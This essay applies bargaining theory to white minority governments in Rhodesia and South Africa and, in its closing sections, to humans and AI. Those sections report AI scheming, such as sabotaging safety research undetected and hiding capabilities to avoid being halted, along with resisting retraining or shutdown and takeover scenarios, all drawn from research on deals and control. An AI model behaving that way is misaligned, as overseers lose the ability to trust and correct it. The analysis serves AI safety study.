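By the second period, the minority can secure only 20 units without a deal, and the majority can secure 40. A settlement then saves 40 units, which the two sides split equally, so the minority ends up with 40 and the majority with 60.

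With 100 units and an even split, the minority's share is 50 plus half the difference between its no-deal payoff and the majority's. It gets 75 units in the first period, when its no-deal payoff is 50 higher than the majority's, and 40 in the second, when it is 20 lower. The minority's share falls by half a unit for every unit its own no-deal payoff falls or the majority's rises, so a government with an undamaged army can still lose bargaining strength because its opponents have become better organised.

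Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, distinguishes what a side gets while talks are stalled from what it would get by leaving them for good. The example uses the first kind of payoff, which fits Smith and Botha, who kept governing between rounds of talks and could return to them. If the minority could get its 60 units only by leaving permanently, the majority would need to offer only slightly more than 60 to keep it negotiating.

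Muthoo also explains that the more patient side gets more than half of the gain. Poverty usually makes people impatient for a deal, but a movement that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait. The even split may therefore overstate what a declining minority would get.

### What an early deal is worth

The table shows what the minority gets over the two periods. In the fourth case, legal recognition helps the majority organise, so the later no-deal payoffs are 10 for the minority and 70 for the majority.

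| What happens | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides make an early deal and keep it | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| They make an early deal, and the majority reopens it later | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| The minority waits and settles later | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| They make an early deal, but the talks hasten the minority's decline | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| The minority waits, as valued by a ruler who foresees no decline | 60 | 75 | 135 |

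A binding early deal gives the minority 50% more than waiting does. Even a deal that the majority later reopens is worth 15 units more than waiting, because the two sides avoid waste in the first period.

The majority, however, would do worse under the binding deal than by waiting. It would get 25 units twice, or 50 in total. If it refused and settled later, it would get 10 and then 60, or 70 in total. A majority that can see its strength growing will therefore reject today's terms if they are permanent.

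The two sides could still agree on something in between. Together they get 200 units if they settle at once and 170 if they wait. Splitting the gain of 30 evenly gives the minority 115 over the two periods, the same as it gets from a deal that the majority later reopens. Negotiating early still leaves the minority better off than waiting, but only by 15 units. It avoids its share of the losses from further conflict but does not lock in its present bargaining strength.

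### The commitment problem

Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is costly, there should always be some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is the commitment problem, which Fearon stresses does not depend on bad intentions or misunderstanding. Even when each side knows exactly what the other wants, the side losing power may attack because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

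In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that this fear causes bargaining to break down into fighting when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the total gain from agreeing.

Changing the example shows why. Suppose the minority could crush its opponents now and secure 60 units in each of the two periods, or 120 in total. To prevent this, the majority must offer at least 120. It can offer at most all 100 units in the first period, plus whatever part of the second period's 100 it will be unable to take for itself. If it will be able to take 40 by then, it can credibly promise the other 60, for a total of 160, which is enough. If it will be able to take 85, it can credibly promise only 15, for a total of 115, and the minority does better by fighting.

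In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell adds that foreign aid can help if it increases what the weaker side can promise. The fund for white farmers that Kissinger proposed in 1976 had this purpose. Africans could not credibly promise that a future government would compensate farmers, but foreign governments could put up the money in advance. Kissinger, however, had not secured that money.

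In Powell's model, a side can use force to settle the matter permanently, but Smith and Botha could not. New recruits replaced the guerrillas whom Rhodesian troops killed, and Botha's state of emergency quietened the townships only while it was in force. Neither man could stop his side's decline with a decisive victory, so the choice was usually whether to make a deal as it declined.

The problem is harder when a concession gives the other side more power. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which in 1939 refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. White voters who rejected small reforms as the first step towards majority rule reasoned the same way.

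Powell reports another result of Fearon's: if each concession shifts the balance of power only slightly, the two sides can go on making concessions without a breakdown, but a concession that shifts it a lot risks one. Rhodesia's offers from 1966 to 1971 divided power into small steps, with African seats rising as African incomes and schooling rose. But a few more seats made little difference unless they gave Africans enough to block constitutional amendments or, later, to form a government. Lifting the ban on the ANC in 1990 caused a bigger jump, since the government could hardly legalise a mass movement in stages.

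### Why rulers delay

If talks hasten the decline, the minority gets 95 from an early deal and 100 from waiting, so it does better to refuse to negotiate. Botha had reason to think he was in this position. The talks might have failed, and once the ANC could recruit and march openly, he could not easily have taken those rights away again.

Optimism is a different reason for delay. A ruler who foresees no decline expects waiting to bring 135, when it will really bring 100. He would still negotiate, because he would expect an early deal to bring 150. But if he also believes that negotiating would start the decline, he expects only 115 from a deal, less than the 135 from standing firm, and he refuses. South Africa's leaders in the 1960s had good reason to think like this, because the economy was growing fast and they had suppressed the opposition.

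Even a short-sighted ruler gains from the early deal in the example, because it yields 75 rather than 60 in the first period alone. Impatience therefore cannot explain delay unless the people who decide get less from the deal than the minority as a whole. Powell models a country with two factions, where the one in power may prefer a larger share of a smaller total. Suppose the governing party and its supporters take 50 of the 60 units that whites can secure without a deal. If a deal brings whites 75 but lets a rival white party govern, the governing party might be left with 30, and it would then reject a deal that benefits whites overall. The National Party was in this position in 1960, when black members of Parliament might have allied with the English-speaking opposition.

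Rulers may also misjudge the other side's strength, because the other side has an incentive to exaggerate it and so is hard to believe. Fearon describes how Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria in 1903 because its leaders were sure that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's generals knew that their army was better than the Russians thought, but they could not prove it without revealing their plans, and the Russians had no reason to take their word for it. Vorster was similarly confident in June 1976, when he estimated that Rhodesia could fight on for 15 years. But Powell, following Fearon, doubts that such ignorance lasts through years of fighting. By August 1979 Rhodesian ministers knew that they were not winning, so misjudgement explains the early refusals better than the later ones.

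Leaders sometimes deliberately make it hard for themselves to give way, for example by promising their voters to stand firm. They can then tell the other side that they cannot concede, and Muthoo finds that this improves their terms if breaking the promise would do them enough harm. If both sides do this, they may end in deadlock.

De Klerk gave up a tool of this kind, a white vote on the final settlement. Giliomee recalls that de Klerk promised in March 1990 to put the completed constitutional proposals to the electorate. In 1992 he asked white voters only whether the talks should continue, and after they said yes they had no further way to stop him. In Northern Ireland, voters were asked in 1998 to approve a finished agreement. If de Klerk had still owed whites a vote on the final text, he could have told the ANC that they would reject cabinet decisions by simple majority. But he might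 have lost the vote, which would have left him with no agreement and no obvious way to restart the talks.

### Rhodesia's offers in order

Rhodesia offers the better test, because whites received several fairly complete sets of terms over 13 years.

| Terms | Who would hold power at first | When a black majority could govern | Protection for whites after that | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tiger*, 1966 | Smith, in a broader interim government under a British governor | When Africans made up about half the A roll | Veto over changes to the main clauses | Smith refused |
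| *Fearless*, 1968 | Much the same, with an easier return to legality | In 7 to more than 30 years, on different estimates | Not settled | Smith refused |
| Agreement of 1971 | Smith | In 2035 at the earliest, by Palley's estimate | 50 permanent seats out of 110, enough to block amendments | Smith accepted, most Africans rejected it |
| Kissinger's terms, 1976 | A half-white Council of State, with white security ministers | Within two years | Left to a later conference | Smith accepted, the nationalists did not |
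| Lancaster House, 1979 | A British governor | After an election in early 1980 | 20 seats out of 100 for seven years, and property guarantees | All parties signed |

The terms for Rhodesia's whites improved until 1971, so negotiating earlier does not always win better ones. In the model, Smith's no-deal payoff was not declining, while Britain had less and less to gain by waiting.

After 1971 the terms available to Smith got worse quickly. By 1976 he had agreed that majority rule would come in two years rather than several decades, and by 1979 the permanent white seats had become temporary. The change came mainly from events outside Rhodesia, above all the Portuguese collapse in 1974, whose timing Smith could not have predicted. Holding out is reasonable as long as the other side's offers are improving, but it is hard to know when they have stopped improving.

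The comparison between 1971 and 1979 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Smith signed the 1971 terms, and they failed because Africans rejected them, not because he delayed. His refusals of 1966 and 1968 are better examples of delay, but those terms also had to pass a test of African opinion, and nobody knows how Africans would have answered in 1966.

Ian Smith's talks with Joshua Nkomo are the clearest case of delay making the terms worse. Smith let them fail in March 1976, and six months later he announced that Rhodesia would have majority rule within two years. Yet Nkomo did not control Mugabe's guerrillas, who were doing more and more of the fighting, so an agreement in March might have split the nationalists without ending the war.

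### The openings white South Africa ignored

In South Africa nobody made the government a series of complete offers, so the missed chances are harder to judge. Historians most often cite Mandela's suggestion of sixty black seats in 1960. The transcript in the ANC's *Nelson Mandela's Testimony at the Treason Trial 1956-60* (1960) shows that he was answering a hypothetical question rather than making an offer.

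On 20 July 1960 a prosecutor asked Mandela whether gradual reform could achieve the democracy he wanted. Mandela answered with a hypothetical: strikes and civil disobedience had led the government to negotiate, and it proposed sixty African members of Parliament, with a review after five years. He said he would accept this as a victory and suspend civil disobedience for that period. If the government then offered another forty seats, he might accept those too, on the same condition. He would never stop asking for the vote for every adult, and he told the court that by such steps "we would eventually be able to get everything that we want".

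Whites would therefore have secured peace for five years at a time, conceding more each time. In the example, this is the deal worth 115, which the majority reopens, rather than the one worth 150. It could still have served whites well, because the steps were small, whites would have had time to get used to sharing Parliament, and Mandela hoped to use each interval to persuade them that the changes would improve race relations.

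His public demands soon grew much larger. In March 1961, according to UCT News' *The trial* (2013), he was the main speaker at a conference of 1,400 delegates in Pietermaritzburg, where he called for a national convention to write a democratic constitution. He repeated the demand in two letters to Hendrik Verwoerd, by then prime minister. All adults would elect the convention, and its majority could decide on any non-racial, democratic constitution.

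Verwoerd's office did not reply to Mandela's letters. His secretary later told a court that they were aggressive and discourteous, and Mandela conceded that this might be partly true. But politer letters would hardly have changed the outcome, because Mandela was asking for more than de Klerk gave in 1992, when principles agreed in advance still bound the elected assembly. Verwoerd would have had to concede almost everything at once, while under far less pressure than de Klerk.

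Giliomee points to some later openings that concerned the homelands:

- In a secret memorandum of 1974, Mandela suggested treating the coming independence of the Transkei, a homeland in the east, as an accomplished fact. The ANC could then ask people there to help in the fight for a democratic South Africa.
- In August 1976, during the Soweto uprising, Vorster's cabinet had Mandela's release on its agenda. No record of a decision survives.
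- Early in 1986 Mandela told the journalist Benjamin Pogrund that he was prepared to consider recognising the independent homelands, and allowed him to pass this on to a cabinet member.

Recognising the homelands would have reduced the number of potential black voters by about 8 million. Giliomee thinks Afrikaner leaders were foolish to waste such chances. But the remaining 14 million would still have outnumbered whites by about three to one. Mandela also treated the homelands in his memorandum as places from which to continue the struggle. Recognition could have made majority rule less frightening to whites, but would not have prevented it.

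Delay also had benefits for whites. They kept real control of Parliament for 34 years after Mandela's testimony, and a white South African who was fifty in 1960 may well have lived out his life under white rule. The delay harmed black South Africans much more than it harmed the whites who were deciding whether to negotiate.

### Whether early deals would have lasted

Mandela told the court in 1960 that he did not know whether the ANC shared his view of the sixty seats. As far as he knew, the organisation had never discussed the question. The government had banned the ANC a few months earlier, and if Mandela had accepted the seats, he would still have had to win over colleagues who were in prison, in hiding or abroad.

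The exiled ANC detested the homelands, and Giliomee believes the movement might have split if Mandela had been free in 1976 and had pressed it to accept the Transkei. He thinks a split would have put South Africa on a quite different course. It might have weakened the opposition, but it would also have left the government with a partner who could not speak for the rest of the opposition. Smith made peace with a similar partner, Bishop Muzorewa, in Rhodesia in 1978 and got no ceasefire. Mandela had far more authority than Muzorewa, though he would have lost some of it by accepting the Transkei.

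White governments had a commitment problem of their own, because they were asking black leaders to trust promises that a white parliament could withdraw. This distrust was one reason Africans rejected the 1971 terms. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2019) summarises a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that when the poor threaten revolt, a promise of better treatment will not satisfy them, since the rich can break it once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing because it lets them enforce the promise. By this reasoning, Africans had least reason to accept the mild reforms that whites found easiest to offer.

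An early deal had to give the majority enough real power to trust the whites, and leave the whites enough power to trust the majority. South Africa's sunset clause of 1992–93 helped to do this, but only for a few years. A similar deal in 1960 or 1971 would have had to protect whites for decades, long after they had stopped being the stronger side.

### Rulers elsewhere

Some rulers have benefited greatly from giving up dictatorship early. *Conceding and Thriving* (Slater and Wong, 2012) examines the ruling parties of Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia, which allowed free elections because they expected to win them. The parties in Taiwan and South Korea chose reform after their vote began to slip in the early 1980s, though they still had plenty of means to resist. Indonesia's party, Golkar, was in a weaker position when the country held democratic elections in 1999, but it was central to every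 governing coalition from then until 2012.

Slater and Wong think a ruling party is most likely to give up dictatorship when it is past the height of its power but still well ahead of its rivals, a stage they call the "bittersweet spot". The party also needs a clear warning that its dominance is fading, such as a poor election result, an economic crisis, mass protest or the loss of a foreign protector. Its leaders must then draw the right conclusion. In a longer article, *The Strength to Concede* (2013), Slater and Wong add that a ruling party exists to keep ruling, so it need not mind giving up dictatorship if it can win elections.

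South Africa's National Party has been described as one that held on too long and became "effectively obsolete" as soon as politics opened up. That is too harsh, since the party won six cabinet posts in 1994. It is also doubtful that the party could ever have opened up politics and kept power in the way Taiwan's ruling party could. The Asian parties could point to decades of growth that had benefited most voters, while the National Party had governed for a white minority whose share of the population kept shrinking. A permanent minority could never win a free election by itself, so the party's leaders could at best hope for black allies or for rules that protected the losers.

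Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* quotes the view of Michael Miller, a political scientist who has studied transitions since 1800, that democratisation is most likely when the resulting shift in power is "as small as possible". The shift can be small because rulers are already weak, or because they expect to be strong in a democracy. A confident white government in the 1960s had a great deal of power and could expect to lose most of it in a free election, so it had more to lose by conceding than a weaker or more popular government. De Klerk's government was weaker, and he also expected his party and its allies to do better among voters than they did.

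His mistake was a common one. Treisman examined 294 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. He summarised historians' accounts of each episode and judged how well it fitted several theories in which rulers choose democracy on purpose. Depending on how he defined democracy, at least one of those theories probably fitted 24 to 36 per cent of the cases. Mistakes by the rulers probably contributed in 66 to 85 per cent. Treisman defines a mistake as a choice that, because of poor information or poor reasoning, was worse for the ruler than another available at the time.

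Treisman's findings give some support to rulers' fear that one concession will lead to another. In 10 to 15 per cent of the episodes, rulers made concessions to strengthen their regime and weakened it instead, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. But other rulers, such as King Louis-Philippe of France in 1848, fell because they refused to compromise until it was too late. As Treisman points out, he studied only cases that ended in democracy. The figures therefore cannot show how often rulers stayed in power after making concessions or after refusing them.

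Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo, whose article *Gaming Democracy* Slater and Wong cite, argue that outgoing elites who write the constitution before they leave can use it to limit later redistribution. This gives a narrower case for negotiating early, which is that a minority that cannot win elections should settle while it can still help write the rules. The National Party did not have to be at the height of its power to do this in 1993, when it agreed the constitutional principles before the election.

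Written rules need someone to enforce them. A short research abstract, *Credible Commitment Problems and Economic Power in South Africa and Zimbabwe* (2013), argues that South Africa's settlement lasted because whites kept control of the economy, which balanced the majority's political power, while Zimbabwe's failed when the minority lost everything. Events in Zimbabwe fit this argument only partly. Mugabe's government kept the reserved white seats for the seven years it had promised and abolished them in 1987. The special guarantee for farmland ran out in 1990. White farmers still owned much of the best land when the government began to seize it in 2000, and their importance to the economy did not protect them.

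## The same argument applied to humans and AI

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also make the case for settling while still strong. People own the computers that AI systems run on and can retrain or shut down a system they do not trust. That power may shrink if AI becomes far more capable, so these writers want humans to settle terms while they can still halt or restrict it. The writers worry most about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

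### What leverage humans have

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni (2026) examines the hope that humans and AI will both keep benefiting because they will go on needing each other. In his model, the two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. He defines an AI's goals as only what its behaviour reliably favours, so the argument does not depend on whether AI has feelings.

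Mohseni asks whether a deal would leave people at least as well off as they were before AI. This is a stricter test than whether the deal is better for them than no deal, because people could lose land, energy and materials to AI if bargaining failed. To avoid that loss, they might accept a deal that left them worse off than if AI had never existed.

If an AI does not care about people at all, humans have two sources of leverage. The AI may depend on something they supply, such as labour or chips, and they may be able to inflict losses on it if there is no deal. Together, these set the most the AI would give up. The table assumes that people need 30 per cent of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and measures the AI's output and losses against what it could produce with full human cooperation.

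| What the AI can produce without humans | Loss humans can impose | Most the AI would give up | Enough for humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 40% | Yes |
| 80% | None | 20% | No |
| 80% | 15% | 35% | Yes |
| 100% | 15% | 15% | No |

Even where the last column is "yes", people might get less than they need. An AI with enough bargaining power would pay them only enough to keep them working, unless they could do better without a deal. If 10 per cent were enough, they might get no more than that.

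AI would no longer depend on people if AI and robots could do all the work that people do, including making chips. People's threats to cause damage would also weaken as AI became more productive. If the damage equalled 15 per cent of an AI's output, the same damage would equal only 1.5 per cent after that output had grown tenfold.

Competition between AIs would raise the price of human help, but never above what the help was worth to the AIs. Humans would also compete with each other to supply it, so only people who controlled something the AIs could not get elsewhere would have leverage. A small group that controlled advanced chips might prosper while most people lost out.

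Once both sources of leverage are gone, people depend on the AI caring about them. Suppose an AI with all the bargaining power can get 9 units of what it values from resources that would give people 1 unit. It will give people those resources only if human welfare has more than 90 per cent of the weight in its decisions. If it becomes capable enough to get 99 units from the same resources, the required weight rises to 99 per cent. Mohseni cautions that such numbers depend on how one measures the two sides' payoffs. He compares people in this position to horses and mules in the United States, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

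### Why Mohseni wants commitments early

Mohseni then adds a second period. After the first agreement, humans can halt the development of more capable, independent AI and keep what they have. Otherwise the two sides bargain again when the AI is stronger.

Suppose the first agreement gives each side 50 units. Further development would raise the total to 300, but humans expect to get only 30 of them, so they halt development. Both sides would be better off if development continued and humans got 100 units and the AI got 200, but the AI cannot credibly promise humans the 100. This is the commitment problem again. If the AI could bind itself to that split during the first period, humans would have no reason to halt development.

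Mohseni concludes that people should build devices that bind AI to future terms while they can still halt the transition. If they wait, they will have to negotiate the device with a stronger AI. The device would also have to bind an AI that might one day outthink whoever enforced it, and he offers no design for one.

Humans may not know when their time to bargain is running out. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it is well disposed towards them. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt an AI on capability alone.

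He states several assumptions that he does not prove. As AI becomes more capable, he assumes that:

- it depends less on humans;
- conflict costs the AI less, relative to its output, and costs humans more;
- its bargaining power grows.

His claim that AI would need near-perfect alignment also assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. He argues separately that misaligned AIs will displace aligned ones unless someone reliably penalises the misaligned ones. This assumes that AIs spread faster when they keep more resources for themselves.

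Some of these assumptions may be wrong. Mohseni accepts that new kinds of work could keep AI dependent on people, and that an AI able to meet its goals without taking anything from humans would leave humans no worse off. His two-period result also treats humanity as one party that can decide to halt, but in practice rival companies and governments would have to stop together.

### Contract and property rights for AI

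In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose a different kind of early settlement, in which the law would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can.

The argument starts from current law, which treats an AI system as its developer's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to retrain it or shut it down, which gives the AI a reason to resist. Each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off if neither tried.

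A promise not to shut AIs down would not solve this, because humans could not credibly commit to keeping it as AI became more capable. A single peace treaty would also fail, because a serious breach might leave nobody to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein rely instead on many small trades, such as computing power in exchange for a medical discovery. In one example, a side that destroys the other at the start gets 10 units, while each round of honest trade gives both sides 4. After three rounds each side has 12, more than it would have gained by attacking.

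This works only if each side expects the other to cooperate. If both expect an attack, attacking first is still the best choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, as soon as AIs can use them to their own benefit. People could keep everything that a weak AI produces, so agreeing to share it would be a believable sign that they meant to cooperate, because they would be giving up something they could have kept.

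The paper considers the danger that society could not easily take the rights back. It says people would probably unite to do so if AIs tried to seize power. But the easier it is to cancel the rights, the less reason an AI has to rely on them.

AIs could also use their earnings to become so powerful that they no longer need peace. Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They also suggest that humans keep some way to make conflict harmful to AIs, such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips.

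Mohseni objects that rights protect people only while trade with them is worth more to the AI than breaking the law. Salib and Goldstein largely accept this for the most powerful AIs, but they think trade could remain worthwhile for a long time. Even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to them and using its limited time and computing power for more valuable work. Mohseni replies that such gains help people only if they exceed the cost of what people need to live on. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how scarce computing power and energy will be, which neither side can know yet.

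*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett 2024) also recommends legal freedoms for misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over. A reader objected that an AI will look for ways around any legal limits. Barnett cited Fearon's point that some settlement is usually better than fighting. The reader answered that such a settlement might amount to extortion, and that an AI paid not to cause harm could later demand more. Barnett's case is stronger for an AI that humans can still catch and punish, because such an AI would risk losing everything it had gained by trading.

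### Paying an AI that is too weak to take over

In 2025 Julian Stastny and his co-authors proposed narrower deals in *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. A "schemer" is a misaligned AI that hides its aims and acts strategically to advance them.

In the paper's hypothetical scenario, an AI in 2028 can do all of a company's software engineering but cannot seize control of the company. It sabotages safety research without being caught, and nine months later the company deploys a more capable misaligned model, which eventually takes over. If the company had paid the first AI to reveal what it was doing, it might never have deployed the second.

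In return for payment, the AI would stop its sabotage, report security weaknesses and show how it could deceive its developers. The company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The foundation would invest most of the money until researchers had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain.

The early AI might accept a deal with humans because its alternatives are poor. The argument concerns systems with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable model to replace it, probably one with different goals. It could help that successor and hope for a reward, but it cannot negotiate with a model that does not exist yet, whereas humans can make it an offer now.

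Both sides therefore have reason to hurry. The humans want help before a more dangerous AI arrives, and the early AI wants something in return before it becomes obsolete.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest a moral reason for similar payments: society may owe misaligned AIs compensation for restricting them to protect the public. Developers could keep copies of early systems and compensate them after the danger had passed, so fairness to an AI would not require releasing it early.

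### Why an AI might doubt the offer

Mohseni's two-period result depends on whether a future, stronger AI will keep its word. In a deal with a weak AI, the first doubt is whether the humans will keep theirs, because they are the stronger side when they make the promise. Redwood Research calls human credibility the "central bottleneck".

An AI cannot take its developer to court. The developer chooses the AI's training data, can read its answers and can rerun the same conversation many times. If the AI admits to being misaligned, the developer keeps that information, but the AI will normally forget the negotiation. Developers also routinely test AIs in invented situations, so a genuine offer may look like another test.

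Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* suggests one remedy. A company would reserve a pair of tags for statements that it promises are true, train its models to recognise the tags and block outsiders from using them. An official would review every use and publish a report each quarter. The company would also save the models it had deployed so that it could compensate them later. But developers would lose some freedom to test their models with false offers, which can reveal how a model behaves when the stakes appear real.

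Other barriers would remain even if AIs trusted the offer. Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers do not know what AIs want, or whether an agreement with one copy in one conversation would bind other copies. Rewarding confessions could also backfire, since an AI might scheme to have something to confess. Salib told Transformer that confessing could leave an AI worse off, because its developers might then modify it or refuse to deploy it.

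Some of what an AI could offer in a deal is also hard to verify. A company can test a security weakness as soon as the AI reports it, but it may not be able to tell whether the AI has done its best on safety research. A promise never to attempt a takeover is even harder to check. Early deals are more likely to work if the company can immediately check the AI's help and reward the AI for it, because neither side then has to trust the other for long.

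Transformer also describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at the AI company Anthropic. They gave Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers made the donation. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take its objections to Fish. The result suggests that giving a model a way to object can change its behaviour, but it is weak evidence that payment would persuade a model determined to scheme to cooperate.

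### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives another reason to settle early. Its main example is an agreement to share future resources that the United States and China would make before either knows which will gain a decisive lead through AI.

Suppose each country has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. If each values every tenfold increase equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each 5,000, so both have much to gain from agreeing. As one becomes more likely to win, it has less reason to share. In this example, both would accept an equal split only while each had between about an 8 and a 92 per cent chance of winning.

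The article is about bargains between people and between states, but its logic also applies to humans and AI. A deal may be possible only while both sides are unsure who will be stronger. That uncertainty is also a reason for caution, since people could give away resources before understanding their value. The article gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where most people who received vouchers for shares of national wealth quickly sold them for trivial sums.

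To limit such mistakes, Forethought suggests capping how much of their future resources people can commit and letting an impartial body cancel badly judged deals. States could also agree to terms that expire, but whichever state was stronger when they expired could demand better terms, and both might race to be the stronger one. Forethought is unsure whether anyone could enforce a large power-sharing deal, but is more hopeful than not.

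### Keeping control instead

Governments have shown more interest in keeping control of AI than in bargaining with it. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to see when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should disclose risks, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham hopes to make these the basis of an international "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027.

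Burnham was proposing rules for developers, not answering the case for deals with AI, but his principle would rule out any bargain that gave AI lasting independence from human control. If humans can keep the power to intervene, they have little reason to trade it for promises they may be unable to enforce.

This depends on whether control will last. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a parliamentary committee a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute called this highly uncertain. If it happens, insisting on permanent control will not be enough to preserve that control.

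Control and bargaining can also support each other, because an AI that humans can still restrain has more reason to accept a modest offer. Barnett thinks governments should use both, and Mohseni wants humans to keep their ability to impose costs on AI.

### How far the two countries compare

Rhodesia and South Africa can be compared with these cases only on leverage and timing. Black Zimbabweans and South Africans were people demanding political rights that white minorities denied them, whereas nobody knows whether AI systems have interests. Mohseni and Redwood Research take their account of the commitment problem from Fearon's work on war, not from southern African history.

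Britain and the Frontline States could help enforce Rhodesia's settlement. South Africa's settlement had no outside enforcer, but the ANC needed white officials, which gave it a reason to keep its five-year promise. An AI that still needed people would have a similar reason to keep its word. No human court could enforce a deal against an AI stronger than every human institution.

Unlike de Klerk, AI developers can try to design the other party to keep its promise. But Mohseni points out that such a constraint is itself a form of alignment. Developers who could install one reliably would have much less need for a bargain.

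No outside power can press humanity to settle with AI as Vorster pressed Smith to settle. Governments can pressure AI companies, but governments also compete with one another, which encourages them to develop AI faster rather than offer it terms. Humans could let their best opportunity to negotiate pass without anyone forcing them to decide.

The biggest difference is that humans may be able to stop the other side from growing stronger, which Smith and Botha could not do. In Mohseni's model, humans can halt AI development after the first period and keep what they have. If humans do have that power, they can turn down a bad deal without having to accept a worse one later, though they would give up the benefits of more capable AI.

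If rival countries will not halt AI development together, or if AIs hide how capable they are, humans are closer to the position of the white governments, and delay will weaken humans' bargaining position. But humans would also have less to bargain with now, because an AI has little reason to make concessions to avoid a halt it does not expect.
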